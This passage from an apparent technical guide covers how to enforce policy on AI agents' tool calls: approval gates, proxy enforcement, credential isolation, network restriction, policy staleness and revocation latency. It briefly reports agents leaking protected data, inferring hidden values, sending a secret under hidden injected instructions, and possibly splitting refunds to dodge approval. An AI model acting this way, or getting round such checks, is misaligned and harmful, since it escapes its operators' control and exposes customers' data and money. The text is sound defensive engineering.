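Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agent. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and contacts the outside system only after SoundGate releases it. Each submission identifies the agent's run and includes a key for the action, such as `refund:A1009`. SoundGate has four properties:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
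- After a rejection, it keeps refusing the action even if the agent submits it again.
- It releases each action only once per run, so a repeated step can't repeat a refund.
- After somebody cancels a run, it refuses everything further from that run.

With SoundGate in place, the action did not go through in any of the 1,200 live runs. To check that it also lets legitimate work proceed, Khan tried it on 20 shop tasks from τ-bench, with every change approved immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 ms in tasks that took 30–40 seconds. The sample is small, but the delay is clearly short. In a separate load test, a version that saves its decisions to disk before replying took about 7–11 ms, which is still tolerable for the support company's five e-mails and refunds a second.

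SoundGate's core is small enough that it nearly meets Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the mechanism completely. Khan proved the safety properties for a mathematical model of the core, then ran the model and the real code side by side through 12 million operations without finding a difference. The work also exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

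SoundGate wouldn't automatically fix the $300 case. It holds only the actions a developer has marked as needing approval, and it has no information that the e-mail depends on the refund. The company could mark such e-mails too, but it would be simpler to have the payment service trigger the confirmation e-mail after issuing the refund.

If a wrapper creates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat. SoundGate also tracks keys separately for each run, so two agents handling the same complaint could each obtain a release for order A1009. So the payment service still needs its own lock.

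All of these guarantees hold only if every action with an outside effect waits for a release. Any tool without a wrapper can bypass SoundGate. Switching to a different kind of workflow engine doesn't remove the need for such a gate. Khan also tested Temporal, which records completed steps to avoid repeating them. It avoided the double action, but a parallel action still ran while an approval was pending.

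### What a check achieves when every call passes it

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a check the agent cannot bypass, a design they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. They have an interest in the result because they work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. The experiments used a simplified prototype, which they have released.

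The prototype is a proxy between the agent and its tools, and the proxy, not the agent, has the tools' credentials. It can deny or hold a call, narrow a query, and remove records or mask fields in the response before the model receives them. The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments, so an agent can't claim to be another one. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and the rules for a particular agent can only restrict this further.

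The researchers ran 3,621 trials across several configurations, using four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. They mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompt with the same agents with the proxy added. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

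| Share of trials | No rules, no proxy | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

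The prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to stop them from obtaining protected data or making forbidden changes. A separate model that reviewed the agent's messages had the same weakness, because the tool calls had already run by the time it received a message. In a comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of trials failed with the reviewer and none failed with the proxy.

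Much of the drop in task fulfilment, from 79.1% to 60.9%, was intended. The policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and all twelve counted as unfulfilled when it did. Fulfilment was 90% on the five tasks the policy should have left alone and 71.7% on the 54 where it should have altered the query or the response. Five tasks are too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

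A trial counts as "safe and useful" only if the agent did the permitted part of the work without a failure or a disclosure. The proxy raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2) in the main estimate, which gives each group of related tasks equal weight. Language models graded this outcome. The gain was 19.1 points with a second grader, so the result doesn't depend on one model's judgement.

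Some information still leaked. Across all the trials with the full proxy, four answers contained a protected e-mail address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a visible name and the company's usual format. In another trial, an agent searched on a hidden field and learned something about its contents from the number of matching records. The proxy had checked every call in both cases, so complete mediation doesn't prevent an agent from inferring protected information from permitted answers.

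Millstone and colleagues explicitly exclude routes that bypass the proxy, so their result shows how much a check can achieve once those routes are closed.

### Closing the other routes

The four main ways to make sure no tool call can skip the check are, from weakest to strongest, wrapping each tool, keeping credentials away from the agent, restricting the network, and checking at the tool itself. They work best in combination.

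Wrapping is the easiest to start with. Khan's wrapper takes 22 lines of Python and required no changes to any framework's source code. The hard part is finding every tool in a large codebase. Khan supplies a program that scans for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and anything inside third-party packages. Wrapping also fails open, because a tool that a developer forgets to wrap still works normally and nobody notices. It is safer to put the check in the one function that the orchestrator uses to start every tool. Even then, the check doesn't cover what a tool does internally, such as the requests that a script sends.

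Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment stops many of those requests, because a script without the payment key can't issue a refund. Anthropic describes this arrangement for agents that write and run their own code. A vault outside the sandbox stores the access tokens, and calls to MCP tools go through a proxy. Anthropic considered narrowly limited tokens an obvious precaution, but relying on them alone would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with one. Keeping the tokens out of the sandbox avoids that guess. Anthropic observes elsewhere that no attacker, user or inventive model can steal a credential from the sandbox if it was never there.

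Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar mechanism. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real credential into outgoing requests for the matching service. This protects the credential from theft but not necessarily from misuse. If the proxy adds the payment key to any request addressed to the payment service, a script can still issue refunds. The component that adds the credential should therefore also enforce the policy check. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox doesn't protect systems that accept requests without a credential, as some internal services do, or stop the agent from using a password it finds in a file or message.

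Network rules that limit where a program can send traffic, known as *egress restriction*, can block a direct request whether or not it carries a credential. Khan tested two ways to make Linux refuse every connection from a tool's process except those to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails closed, with an error the first time somebody runs it. Khan recommends these rules over wrappers alone wherever the operating system supports them. A real agent also has to reach its language model, so it is easier to run the tools in a separate restricted process and leave the orchestrator outside it.

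These rules don't cover effects that never use the network, such as a tool writing a file that another program later acts on. In Khan's tests, an unwrapped tool got through on all three local channels tested (a file, a local connection and shared memory) until a further operating-system restriction blocked those channels.

Network rules also do little to control what is sent to a permitted destination. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox covers every program that a command starts, but according to Anthropic it checks only the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted contents. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service, while hidden instructions told it to include a secret. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24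 in another. When the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests, the legitimate uploads worked again, but the secrets were sent with them. The study was small and used a single model, but the flaw was in the rule, which checked only the address.

A check at the tool itself is the hardest to avoid, because every route to a refund ends at the payment service. It applies even to calls from a forgotten tool, a script or a colleague's maintenance job. Its main limitations are that it has no access to the conversation and protects only the payment service's own operations. If agents can issue store credit through a different service, the refund check won't stop them from giving money away there.

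The support company should first move the payment key from the agents' machines to the gateway. It should then block direct connections from the process that runs tools, and configure the payment service to accept agents' refunds only from the gateway. Before each release, an engineer can test this by requesting a refund from inside the `run_script` environment and confirming that the connection fails. The engineer should also repeat the request on a test system with the network rule switched off, because a working rule would hide a payment service that accepts requests without the key. To find routes that nobody thought to test, the company can compare the payment service's log with the gateway's decisions.

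## Sending policy to the evaluators and limiting how old it can get

Even when every tool call goes through a check, the check can give the wrong answer if it uses an old policy or old data. Suppose refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval, and at noon the support company's security team lowers the threshold to $100. Each copy of the gateway has its own copy of the policy, so for a while some gateways will still let a $150 refund through without approval. *Staleness* is how far the policy or data used for a decision lags behind the current version.

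### Four things that go stale separately

A single refund can depend on four kinds of stored information, each with its own age:

| What a component stores | Example | What limits its age | Does a central decision service remove the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | Refunds above $100 need approval | How often the decision point fetches the policy | Mostly, because there are far fewer copies to update |
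| Facts about users and resources | Order A1009 cost $40 and has had no refund | How quickly changes reach the copy that the decision point reads | Only if the service reads the original record every time |
| Past decisions | "support-17 may read this customer's orders" | The time-to-live (TTL), after which the gateway must ask again | No, and gateways often store answers to avoid the trip to the service |
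| Credentials | A token that the payment service accepts | The token's expiry time | No, because the payment service may accept the token without asking anyone |

These ages can add up. Suppose a decision point allows a call under a policy that is 125 seconds out of date, and the gateway reuses that decision for five minutes. By the end of that time, the gateway is applying a rule that the security team replaced 425 seconds earlier.

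Facts such as group membership can take much longer to update than rules. In Google Cloud's permissions system, a policy change typically takes about two minutes to reach every server, while a change to a group's membership takes several minutes and potentially hours, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding them, and they keep the group's access until the removal takes effect. Amazon's equivalent service is also *eventually consistent*, meaning that its copies may disagree for a while before they all reach the new value. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises developers to design their applications to handle the delay. A company that builds a central decision service on either system inherits a delay it doesn't control.

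*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a membership change that spreads too slowly can expose data during normal operation, even without an attacker.

### How a new policy reaches a decision point

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine that can run as a sidecar or next to a gateway. It fetches its rules in a *bundle*, a compressed archive of policy files and data. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes the cycle:

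1. OPA polls a server and includes the identifier of the last bundle it activated. If the server has nothing new, it replies "not modified", and OPA waits until the next poll.
2. If there is a new bundle, OPA downloads it.
3. If the operator has configured signing, OPA verifies the bundle's signature with a public key that it received separately. The signed list of files must match the bundle's contents exactly, and each file must match its recorded hash.
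4. OPA activates the bundle, which replaces the old rules and data without a restart.
5. If any of this fails, OPA keeps using the bundle it already has and reports the error.

OPA can also save each activated bundle to disk, but this option is off by default. Without it, an OPA instance that restarts while the server is unreachable has no policy from the server.

Engineers often call step 5 "keeping the last good copy", where "good" means only that OPA activated the copy successfully. A bundle with valid syntax and a valid signature can still allow every refund.

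A valid signature doesn't show that a bundle is recent, either. OPA ignores the signing time during verification, so someone who controls the server could send last month's signed bundle and OPA would accept it. To catch this, the support company can label each bundle with a revision and compare the revision each OPA is using with the latest one.

For data that changes often, the server can send a *delta bundle*, which contains only the changes. Delta bundles can't change rules, can't be signed, and are lost when OPA restarts, even if saving to disk is turned on. So if OPA restarts during an outage, a fraud list updated this way goes back to its state in the last full bundle.

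They are also dangerous in one special case, because an empty list of changes deletes all the data. If the refund rule denies accounts on a fraud list, sending an empty list by mistake lets every fraudulent account through. Fail-safe defaults help here too, because if the rule used a list of approved accounts, the same mistake would stop refunds instead.

### Working out the worst case

Staleness is greatest when the security team publishes a bundle just after a decision point has polled. The decision point then has to wait for its next poll before it can download and activate the new version:

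$$S_{\max} = I_{\max} + t_{\text{transfer}} + t_{\text{activate}}$$

Here $I_{\max}$ is the longest interval between polls. By default, OPA waits at least 60 and at most 120 seconds between downloads, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*. If transfer and activation together take 5 seconds, the worst case is 125 seconds. At 100 calls a second, the support company's agents make 12,500 calls in that time: 11,875 reads, about 612 e-mails, and 12 or 13 refunds worth $500.

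For this to happen, every decision point must have polled just before the team published the bundle. If the waits are spread evenly between 60 and 120 seconds, the average lag is about 52 seconds, or 5,200 calls. Most of those calls would get the same answer under either policy. Lowering the approval threshold from $200 to $100 affects only refunds between those amounts, and two minutes may include one such refund or none.

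Changing how OPA polls can reduce the worst case considerably:

| Polling method | Longest wait | Worst-case staleness | Calls under the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA's default | 120 s | 125 s | 12,500 |
| Every 6–12 seconds | 12 s | 17 s | 1,700 |
| Long polling | close to 0 | about 5 s | about 500 |

The 6–12 second setting comes from an example configuration for OSDU, a data platform for the energy industry. Polling this often puts little load on the server. Even if each of the 100 agents had its own sidecar, the server would receive only about 11 requests a second and would answer nearly all of them with "not modified".

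With *long polling*, the server holds each request open until it has a new bundle or a timeout passes. If the server doesn't support this, OPA goes back to ordinary polling. A team could therefore believe that its policies arrive within 5 seconds when they take up to 125, without any visible failure. Teams can catch this by timing a real policy change from publication to the first decision that uses it.

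The formula also assumes that polls succeed. If the bundle server is down for an hour, OPA keeps using the old bundle, and staleness exceeds an hour. The company should choose a maximum age and raise an alarm when the bundle at any decision point exceeds it. A later section on outages covers whether refunds should also stop at that point.

### Making sure a check is recent enough

More frequent polling shortens the delay, but it doesn't guarantee that a decision reflects a particular change. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a central permission system that provides this guarantee. Google uses Zanzibar for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and many other services, and it stores more than two trillion permission entries. Although the service is central, it works from copies of its data in more than 30 locations.

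The system has to prevent what its designers call the "new enemy" problem. Here is one of their examples, with illustrative times added:

1. At 12:00:00, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document.
2. At 12:00:05, Charlie adds new material to the document at Alice's request.
3. At 12:00:06, Bob opens the document. The server that checks his access has a copy of the list from 11:59:58, which still includes him, so he can read the new material.

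Bob could already read the old text, so a few more seconds of access to it would do little harm. The damage comes from applying an old permission list to new content. Similarly, the support company might revoke the agents' access to a customer's file before a lawyer adds notes about a dispute. An agent checked against the old list could still read the notes and quote them in an e-mail to the customer.

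Zanzibar could avoid the problem by always checking the latest data, but then servers around the world would have to synchronize on every request. Instead, it uses a token called a *zookie*:

1. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service checks his permission against the latest data. Zanzibar returns a zookie that encodes the time of this check.
2. The document service stores the zookie together with the new material.
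3. When Bob opens the document, the document service includes the zookie in its permission request. Zanzibar can then use any copy of the data that is at least as recent as the zookie.

If Alice's removal of Bob has timestamp $T_r$ and the new material has timestamp $T_c$, then $T_r < T_c$. Any check that uses data from time $T \geq T_c$ must therefore include the removal. This only works if the timestamps reflect the true order of events across data centres. Zanzibar gets this ordering from Spanner, Google's global database.

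The method is fast because a check only needs data at least as recent as its zookie, and a nearby copy is usually recent enough. Checks with zookies more than 10 seconds old are about a hundred times as common as checks with newer zookies, and servers in the same region can answer most of these older-zookie checks. Pang and colleagues report that 95% of responses took less than 10 ms and that availability stayed above 99.999% over three years. In a sample week, median latency for checks with older zookies peaked at about 3 ms, and 99.9th-percentile latency peaked at about 93 ms.

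The 99.999% availability figure counts a request as successful if the answer arrives within 5 seconds, or within 15 seconds if the request needs very recent data. A gateway that times out after one second could have more than 0.001% of its requests fail.

Few companies need a system like Zanzibar, but its idea of a minimum version is easy to borrow. The support company could number its policy revisions and attach the lowest acceptable number to each task. A gateway with revision 41 that receives a call requiring revision 42 would fetch the new bundle before deciding. Numbering helps because OPA accepts any text as a revision. OPA's documentation uses a Git commit hash as its example, and comparing two hashes doesn't show which is newer.

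Zanzibar also prevents servers from applying different rules to the same request. Its servers load new configurations at slightly different times, so a monitoring job identifies the versions that all of them have, and every server that helps answer a request uses the same one. OPA's copies poll independently, so two gateways can apply different policies for up to two minutes. If one gateway holds an agent's $150 refund for approval, the agent might try again and reach another gateway that still has the $200 threshold. Sending all of a task's calls through the same gateway would prevent this.

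### How long to reuse an answer

Kubernetes can send permission checks to an external service and cache the answers. By default, version 1.36 keeps an "allowed" answer for five minutes and a "denied" answer for 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Configuration (v1)*. Operators can change these times or turn off either cache. The corresponding defaults in KubeArchive, a tool for storing old Kubernetes records, are ten minutes and one minute, according to its *Cache Expiration Time* documentation.

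Both systems store "allowed" answers ten times as long as refusals. This is convenient for someone who has just gained access, because an old refusal expires sooner. Most requests are probably legitimate, so storing the "allowed" answers also saves the most work.

For an agent that can do damage, though, it is the wrong way round. An outdated permission lets through calls that the policy now forbids, which is worse than the delay to legitimate work caused by an outdated refusal. A misbehaving agent that makes 10 calls a second could make 3,000 calls in five minutes under one stored permission.

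Some answers are unsafe to reuse even for a second. For example, if a rule allows a refund only when the order has had no earlier refund, the answer changes as soon as the first refund succeeds. A gateway that has stored "allow" for a $40 refund on order A1009 will let the same refund through again. The cache must also distinguish calls by every detail the rule uses. If it ignores the amount, a stored "allow" for a $40 refund could be used to approve a $400 one.

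The support company doesn't need to cache decisions. Its reads go to sidecars, which can answer in about 0.2 ms, so a cache would save almost no time. E-mails and refunds total five calls a second, few enough to check each one afresh.

### The gap between the check and the action

Even a decision based on current information can be out of date when the action runs. The gap between the decision and the action is usually milliseconds, but it can be hours if the action has to wait for a person's approval.

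*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with live models on DSH, a prototype system for running agents. One session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. Meanwhile, another session got approval for its own change and saved it. When DSH released the queued change, it checked the session's identity, the file's path, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, all of which were still valid. But it didn't check whether the file had changed since the request, so the older change overwrote the newer one.

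The remedy is to record the file's revision number in the approval and compare it with the current number before writing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 constructed cases:

| Situation | Cases | Overwrites of newer data without the comparison | Writes applied with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| File changed after approval | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| File unchanged | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| File changed, then someone approved the write again | 100 | 0 | 100 |

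Comparing revision numbers still let all 140 valid writes through. This result is more useful than the detection of changed revision numbers, which was expected. The study doesn't show how often revision conflicts happen in practice, since only one live run reached the point of overwriting newer data.

Giving approvals an expiry time doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that a short limit rejects requests that a person has reviewed carefully, while a long one still lets through conflicts caused by quick edits.

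The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose a $300 refund on order B2040 waits 20 minutes for a supervisor's approval, and meanwhile another agent gives the customer a partial refund of $150. If the approval is for revision 7 of the order and the partial refund creates revision 8, the approval no longer applies and the supervisor has to review the refund again.

The comparison and the write must also form one *atomic* step, so that nothing can change between them. The payment service's lock on the order already achieves this for two simultaneous refunds. A conditional update to its database does the same for revision numbers:

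```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 300, revision = 8
WHERE id = 'B2040' AND revision = 7;
```

If the order is already at revision 8, this command changes nothing and the payment service refuses the refund. A gateway or central decision service can't do the same unless it also controls the order's record.

If an outside card company moves the money, the database can't include that company's systems in its atomic step. The payment service should therefore use the conditional update to record the refund as pending before sending it to the card company. The request should include a unique key so that the card company can recognize and ignore repeats.

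### Fast or staged rollout

Sending out new policies quickly limits staleness, but it also spreads mistakes quickly. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025, for example, began with a faulty policy change that spread worldwide within seconds. If the support company publishes a bundle that accidentally denies every refund, all its gateways will have it within about two minutes. A correction, once published, then takes up to another 125 seconds to reach them.

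The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which a few decision points get the new policy first. With OPA, a team can do this by giving each group of decision points a different bundle address. But the decision points that wait keep using the old policy for longer. Suppose one gateway, serving five of the 100 agents, gets the new policy half an hour before the others. The other 95 agents could then work under the old policy for up to 1,925 seconds and make about 183,000 calls.

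It isn't a very good test either. Five agents issue only about nine refunds in half an hour, and quite possibly none would be between $100 and $200. A mistake in the new threshold could easily go unnoticed until everyone had it.

Replaying recorded calls is a better way to test rare cases. The company makes 8,640 refunds a day, and an engineer can run the old and new policies on all of them and look at every case where the results differ. This takes no time away from the live system, but the records must include the facts behind each decision. Replay can't show how agents will react to the new policy, so that requires a live trial. For example, an agent that needs approval for a $150 refund might split it into two refunds of $75.

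How quickly the company releases a change should depend on what could go wrong in the meantime. A change that loosens a rule is rarely urgent, so it can go through a replay and then a staged rollout. During an active fraud, even half an hour is too long to wait, so the company should have a separate, fast channel that can only block things, such as a list of suspended tools and customer accounts. Adding an entry to that list by mistake could stop legitimate work, but it couldn't authorize a payment.

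Delta bundles with long polling are fast enough for this channel. But because OPA can't verify their signatures, the company has to protect the server and the connection to it, and the server should refuse to send an empty list of changes. Each addition to the blocklist should also go into the next full bundle, so that a restart doesn't remove it.

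## Withdrawing permission from an agent that is already running

Sometimes a company has to stop a single agent instead of changing the policy for all of them. Suppose the support company's security team notices that the agent `support-17` is refunding orders nobody complained about, and at noon withdraws its permission to issue refunds. *Revocation latency* is the time from withdrawing a permission to the last call that succeeds under it. If the payment service accepts the agent's last refund at 12:04, the latency is four minutes.

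How much harm an agent can do after its permission is revoked depends on how fast it works. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of a credential that keeps working for 60 seconds after someone revokes it. In that time, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 unauthorized requests. An agent can make 6,000 at 100 calls a second, or 600,000 at 10,000 calls a second. A delay that was acceptable for human users can therefore be far too long for agents.

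### Four ways to end a permission

A credential is a stored copy of a permission, and it can still work after the permission is withdrawn. Parakhin compares this to processors, which keep copies of memory in caches and need rules for discarding a copy when the original changes. The comparison leads to four strategies. In the table, $v$ is the agent's call rate, $d$ the network delay and $c$ the interval between checks.

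| Strategy | How the permission ends | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Push | The central service sends a notice to every holder | $v \times d$ |
| Periodic check | The holder regularly asks whether the permission is still valid | $v \times (d + c)$ |
| Expiry | The credential stops working when its TTL runs out | $v \times \text{TTL}$ |
| Call budget | The credential works for $n$ calls, and then the holder must renew it | $n$ |

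With a call budget of 50, the central service issues a credential that is good for 50 calls. After the last call, the agent has to ask for a new credential, and the service refuses if someone has revoked its permission. An agent that has already used 20 calls when the revocation happens can make 30 more, however fast it works. By contrast, a rate limit slows a revoked agent down but leaves its credential valid.

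Parakhin simulated the strategies in time steps called ticks, which have no fixed length. In the main scenario, one agent updating sales records makes 100 calls a tick and loses its permission at the very start:

| Strategy | Setting | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | TTL of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Call budget | 50 calls | 50 |

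The agent's rate never varies, so all ten runs gave the same result and the simulation does little more than multiply the settings together. (The periodic-check figure assumes a network delay of one tick, and would be 2,800 with the 5 ticks used for push.) The budget's 120-fold advantage over expiry comes from the settings chosen, since a TTL of half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls. The two limits differ more fundamentally when the agent speeds up, because at 1,000 calls a tick the same TTL would allow 60,000 calls and the same budget would still allow 50.

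In a banking scenario, the budget did no better than expiry. A payment agent had passed its authority down a chain of three agents, each of which made a call in about half the ticks. After a revocation at tick 100, the average numbers of unauthorized calls were:

- push: 14.9
- expiry: 29.9
- call budget: 32.3
- periodic check: 35.3

The settings explain this. The TTL was 120 ticks, so the credentials expired 20 ticks after the revocation at tick 100, and three agents making half a call per tick make about 30 calls in that time. Each agent had a budget of 60 calls and had used about 50 by the revocation, so the three agents also had about 30 calls left in total. The number of calls made after revocation varied much more between runs with the budget (standard deviation 13.0) than with expiry (2.6).

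In a third scenario, a monitor automatically revoked an agent's permission after a burst of activity. Expiry allowed 2,951 calls and the budget allowed 16, but the credential never expired because its TTL was ten times as long as the simulation. Periodic checks did better than push here, allowing about 11 calls while push allowed 108, because the next check came about two ticks after the revocation and the push notice took ten.

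### What a call budget leaves open

Parakhin proves that a budget's limit doesn't depend on the call rate. This is a narrower result than Tallam describes, which is a formal proof that revocation by expiry fails at the speed of agents. Expiry can give the same limit if something else caps the rate. For example, if a gateway never lets an agent make more than 10 calls a second, a 5-second TTL allows at most 50 calls.

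The evidence is also limited to simulations of one to ten agents, with no real network or identity provider. A designer would need to settle several further points before relying on a budget:

- **Which calls remain.** A budget limits the number of calls but not the harm each one does. A compromised agent could spend its last 50 calls on refunds instead of order lookups, which would cost $2,000 at the average of $40. Parakhin acknowledges this and leaves it as an open problem.
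- **How many budgets there are.** The limit applies to each permission separately. If an agent can give ten helpers 50 calls each, the helpers can make 500 calls between them. Helpers should draw on the budget of the agent that started them.
- **How long it lasts.** An average support agent issues 3.6 refunds an hour, so a budget of 50 refunds would last about 14 hours. A budget therefore needs a TTL as well, with the credential ending at whichever limit comes first.
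- **Who keeps count.** The agent mustn't be able to reset the counter, so it belongs in a sidecar, a gateway or the tool's own server. As with the hourly refund limit, several gateways would have to share one.

### Asking on every call is a budget of one

With a budget of one, the holder has to contact the central service before each call. A central check on every call and a long-lived credential are therefore the two extremes of the same scheme. A larger budget can allow more unauthorized calls after permission is withdrawn, but it requires fewer renewals, since a budget of $n$ needs one for every $n$ calls. If a renewal takes as long as a call, a budget of 50 adds 2% to the time the calls take, a budget of 10 adds 10%, and a budget of one doubles it.

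Suppose `support-17` is misbehaving and makes 10 calls a second, and a trip to the central service takes 0.1 seconds:

| Design | Most calls after revocation | Calls per renewal | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL of 300 s | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 ms |
| TTL of 60 s | 600 | 600 | 0.17 ms |
| Budget of 50 | 50 | 50 | 2 ms |
| Budget of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 ms |
| Central check on every call | about 1 | 1 | 100 ms |

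The last row isn't zero, because the service may approve a call just before the revocation, and at 10 calls a second about one call is in flight at any time. The figure assumes the service reads current data. If its copy of the permissions is a minute old, the agent can make another 600 calls.

At a steady 10 calls a second, a 60-second TTL is equivalent to a budget of 600 calls. The choice between them matters when an agent's call rate can change suddenly, such as when a support agent goes from one call a second to ten.

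The support company can use different settings for different tools. The gateway already makes a fresh check for every e-mail and refund, a total of five a second, so it can send each check to the central service. At most about one unauthorized refund, costing about $40, would then get through. For reads, the sidecars could use a budget of 50 reads with a 60-second TTL. An average agent makes 0.95 reads a second and would use up its budget in about 53 seconds, so the 100 agents would need about two renewals a second in total. The central service would then handle about seven requests a second instead of 100.

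### How fast push is in practice

Companies already push revocations for human logins. The usual standard is the *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which defines messages that a login provider and the services relying on it can exchange, such as "session revoked", "credential changed" and "risk level changed". It covers "human or robotic users", so a company can apply it to agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum features products need for some of these messages.

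CAEP's event definitions set no deadline for delivery. A message can include both the time of the revocation and the time the provider issued the message, and in one of the standard's examples these are 168 seconds apart. An agent making 10 calls a second would make 1,680 calls before the provider issued the message.

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, has a mechanism based on CAEP called *continuous access evaluation*. Without it, an access token normally works for about an hour, because each service checks the token's signature and expiry time without asking Entra. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. With continuous access evaluation, a revocation works like this:

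1. An administrator revokes a user's sessions, and Entra sends a notice to the services that support the mechanism.
2. The user's program presents its token to one of those services, such as Exchange.
3. The service finds the notice and rejects the token, even though the token hasn't expired.
4. The program goes back to Entra, which evaluates the user's access again.

Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership can take up to a day, so if the support company removed `support-17` from a "refund agents" group, the agent might keep its access until the next day. Microsoft recommends explicitly revoking the user's sessions when such a change has to take effect immediately.

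Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) measured the delays for user accounts, with three measurements for each combination of service and event:

| Service or documented limit | Typical delay | Calls at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams | 10–40 s | 100–400 |
| Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | Up to 3,000 |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes | Dozens to thousands |
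| Microsoft's stated maximum | 15 minutes | 9,000 |

The three measurements show that push can be as slow as a five-minute TTL, though they are too few for precise averages. Only a rule about network location took effect instantly, because the service receives the caller's address with each request and can apply the rule without waiting for a notice.

Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services that Insinuator could check supported the mechanism, and the calling program has to request a token that uses it. Someone with a stolen long-term credential could request an ordinary token instead. Tokens that use the mechanism can last up to 28 hours because a notice is expected to end them sooner if necessary. If no notice arrives, an agent could make about a million calls before its token expires. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by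 setting a sign-in frequency.

Support for software accounts, the closest equivalent to agents, is even narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, which had the least predictable delays in Insinuator's tests. Other companies' services can't register to receive the notices, so the support company's payment service would need a separate way to find out that an agent's permission has been withdrawn.

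A system built for agents could revoke permission much faster. Tallam describes AITH, a delegation protocol for agents that pushes revocations within one second. In that time, `support-17` could make about 10 calls.

### A notice can arrive and change nothing

The formula for push assumes that a delivered notice takes effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test in which it didn't. The test used two receivers, each of which passed revocation notices to its own four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent a CAEP notice to both receivers. The researchers then blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

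That receiver acknowledged the notice and saved it to disk, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But of the 225 test calls, 112 went to the receiver's four gateways, which let them all through, and each one changed a file or a database row. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways denied every call. The 112 reflects how the calls were divided between the gateways and doesn't measure how often such faults happen.

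Liu and colleagues split a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores the notice.
5. Every gateway enforces the revocation and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated observation period.

A working system and a broken one can look identical up to stage 4, so a dashboard that shows "revoked" when the receiver acknowledges the notice can do so while refunds continue.

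Another test used a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, for ten tasks involving files and databases. Its access was revoked after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 further calls the agent made across 20 runs. When the notice reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls and 145 changes. The model completed few of the tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how often a stronger agent would make calls, but it confirms that the problem isn't limited to scripted calls.

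Adding a second delivery route doesn't necessarily help. Keycloak also lets receivers poll for notices, but it had already marked this one as delivered, so there was nothing left to collect. The sender should keep trying until every gateway has returned a receipt. Liu and colleagues simulated push with an independent repair route for 1,000 gateways. With 20% of the normal delivery suppressed, this combination allowed 0.9 stale calls per gateway, compared with about 50 when gateways polled a log. At 50% suppression it allowed 1.7, but exceeded the researchers' preset message limit.

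Expiry and call budgets are useful as a backstop because neither needs a notice to arrive. A gateway that misses the notice will still refuse the agent when its credential runs out. (If the renewal service is down at that moment, legitimate agents lose access too, which is a question for the next section.)

### Delegated and queued work

An agent can start work that continues after the agent itself stops. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that long tasks may outlast the tokens they started with, so agents need a way to renew their tokens. If the security team revokes only the current token, the agent may be able to get another. For an agent that is compromised or no longer needed, the paper recommends deleting its identity and making sure the deletion reaches every connected system.

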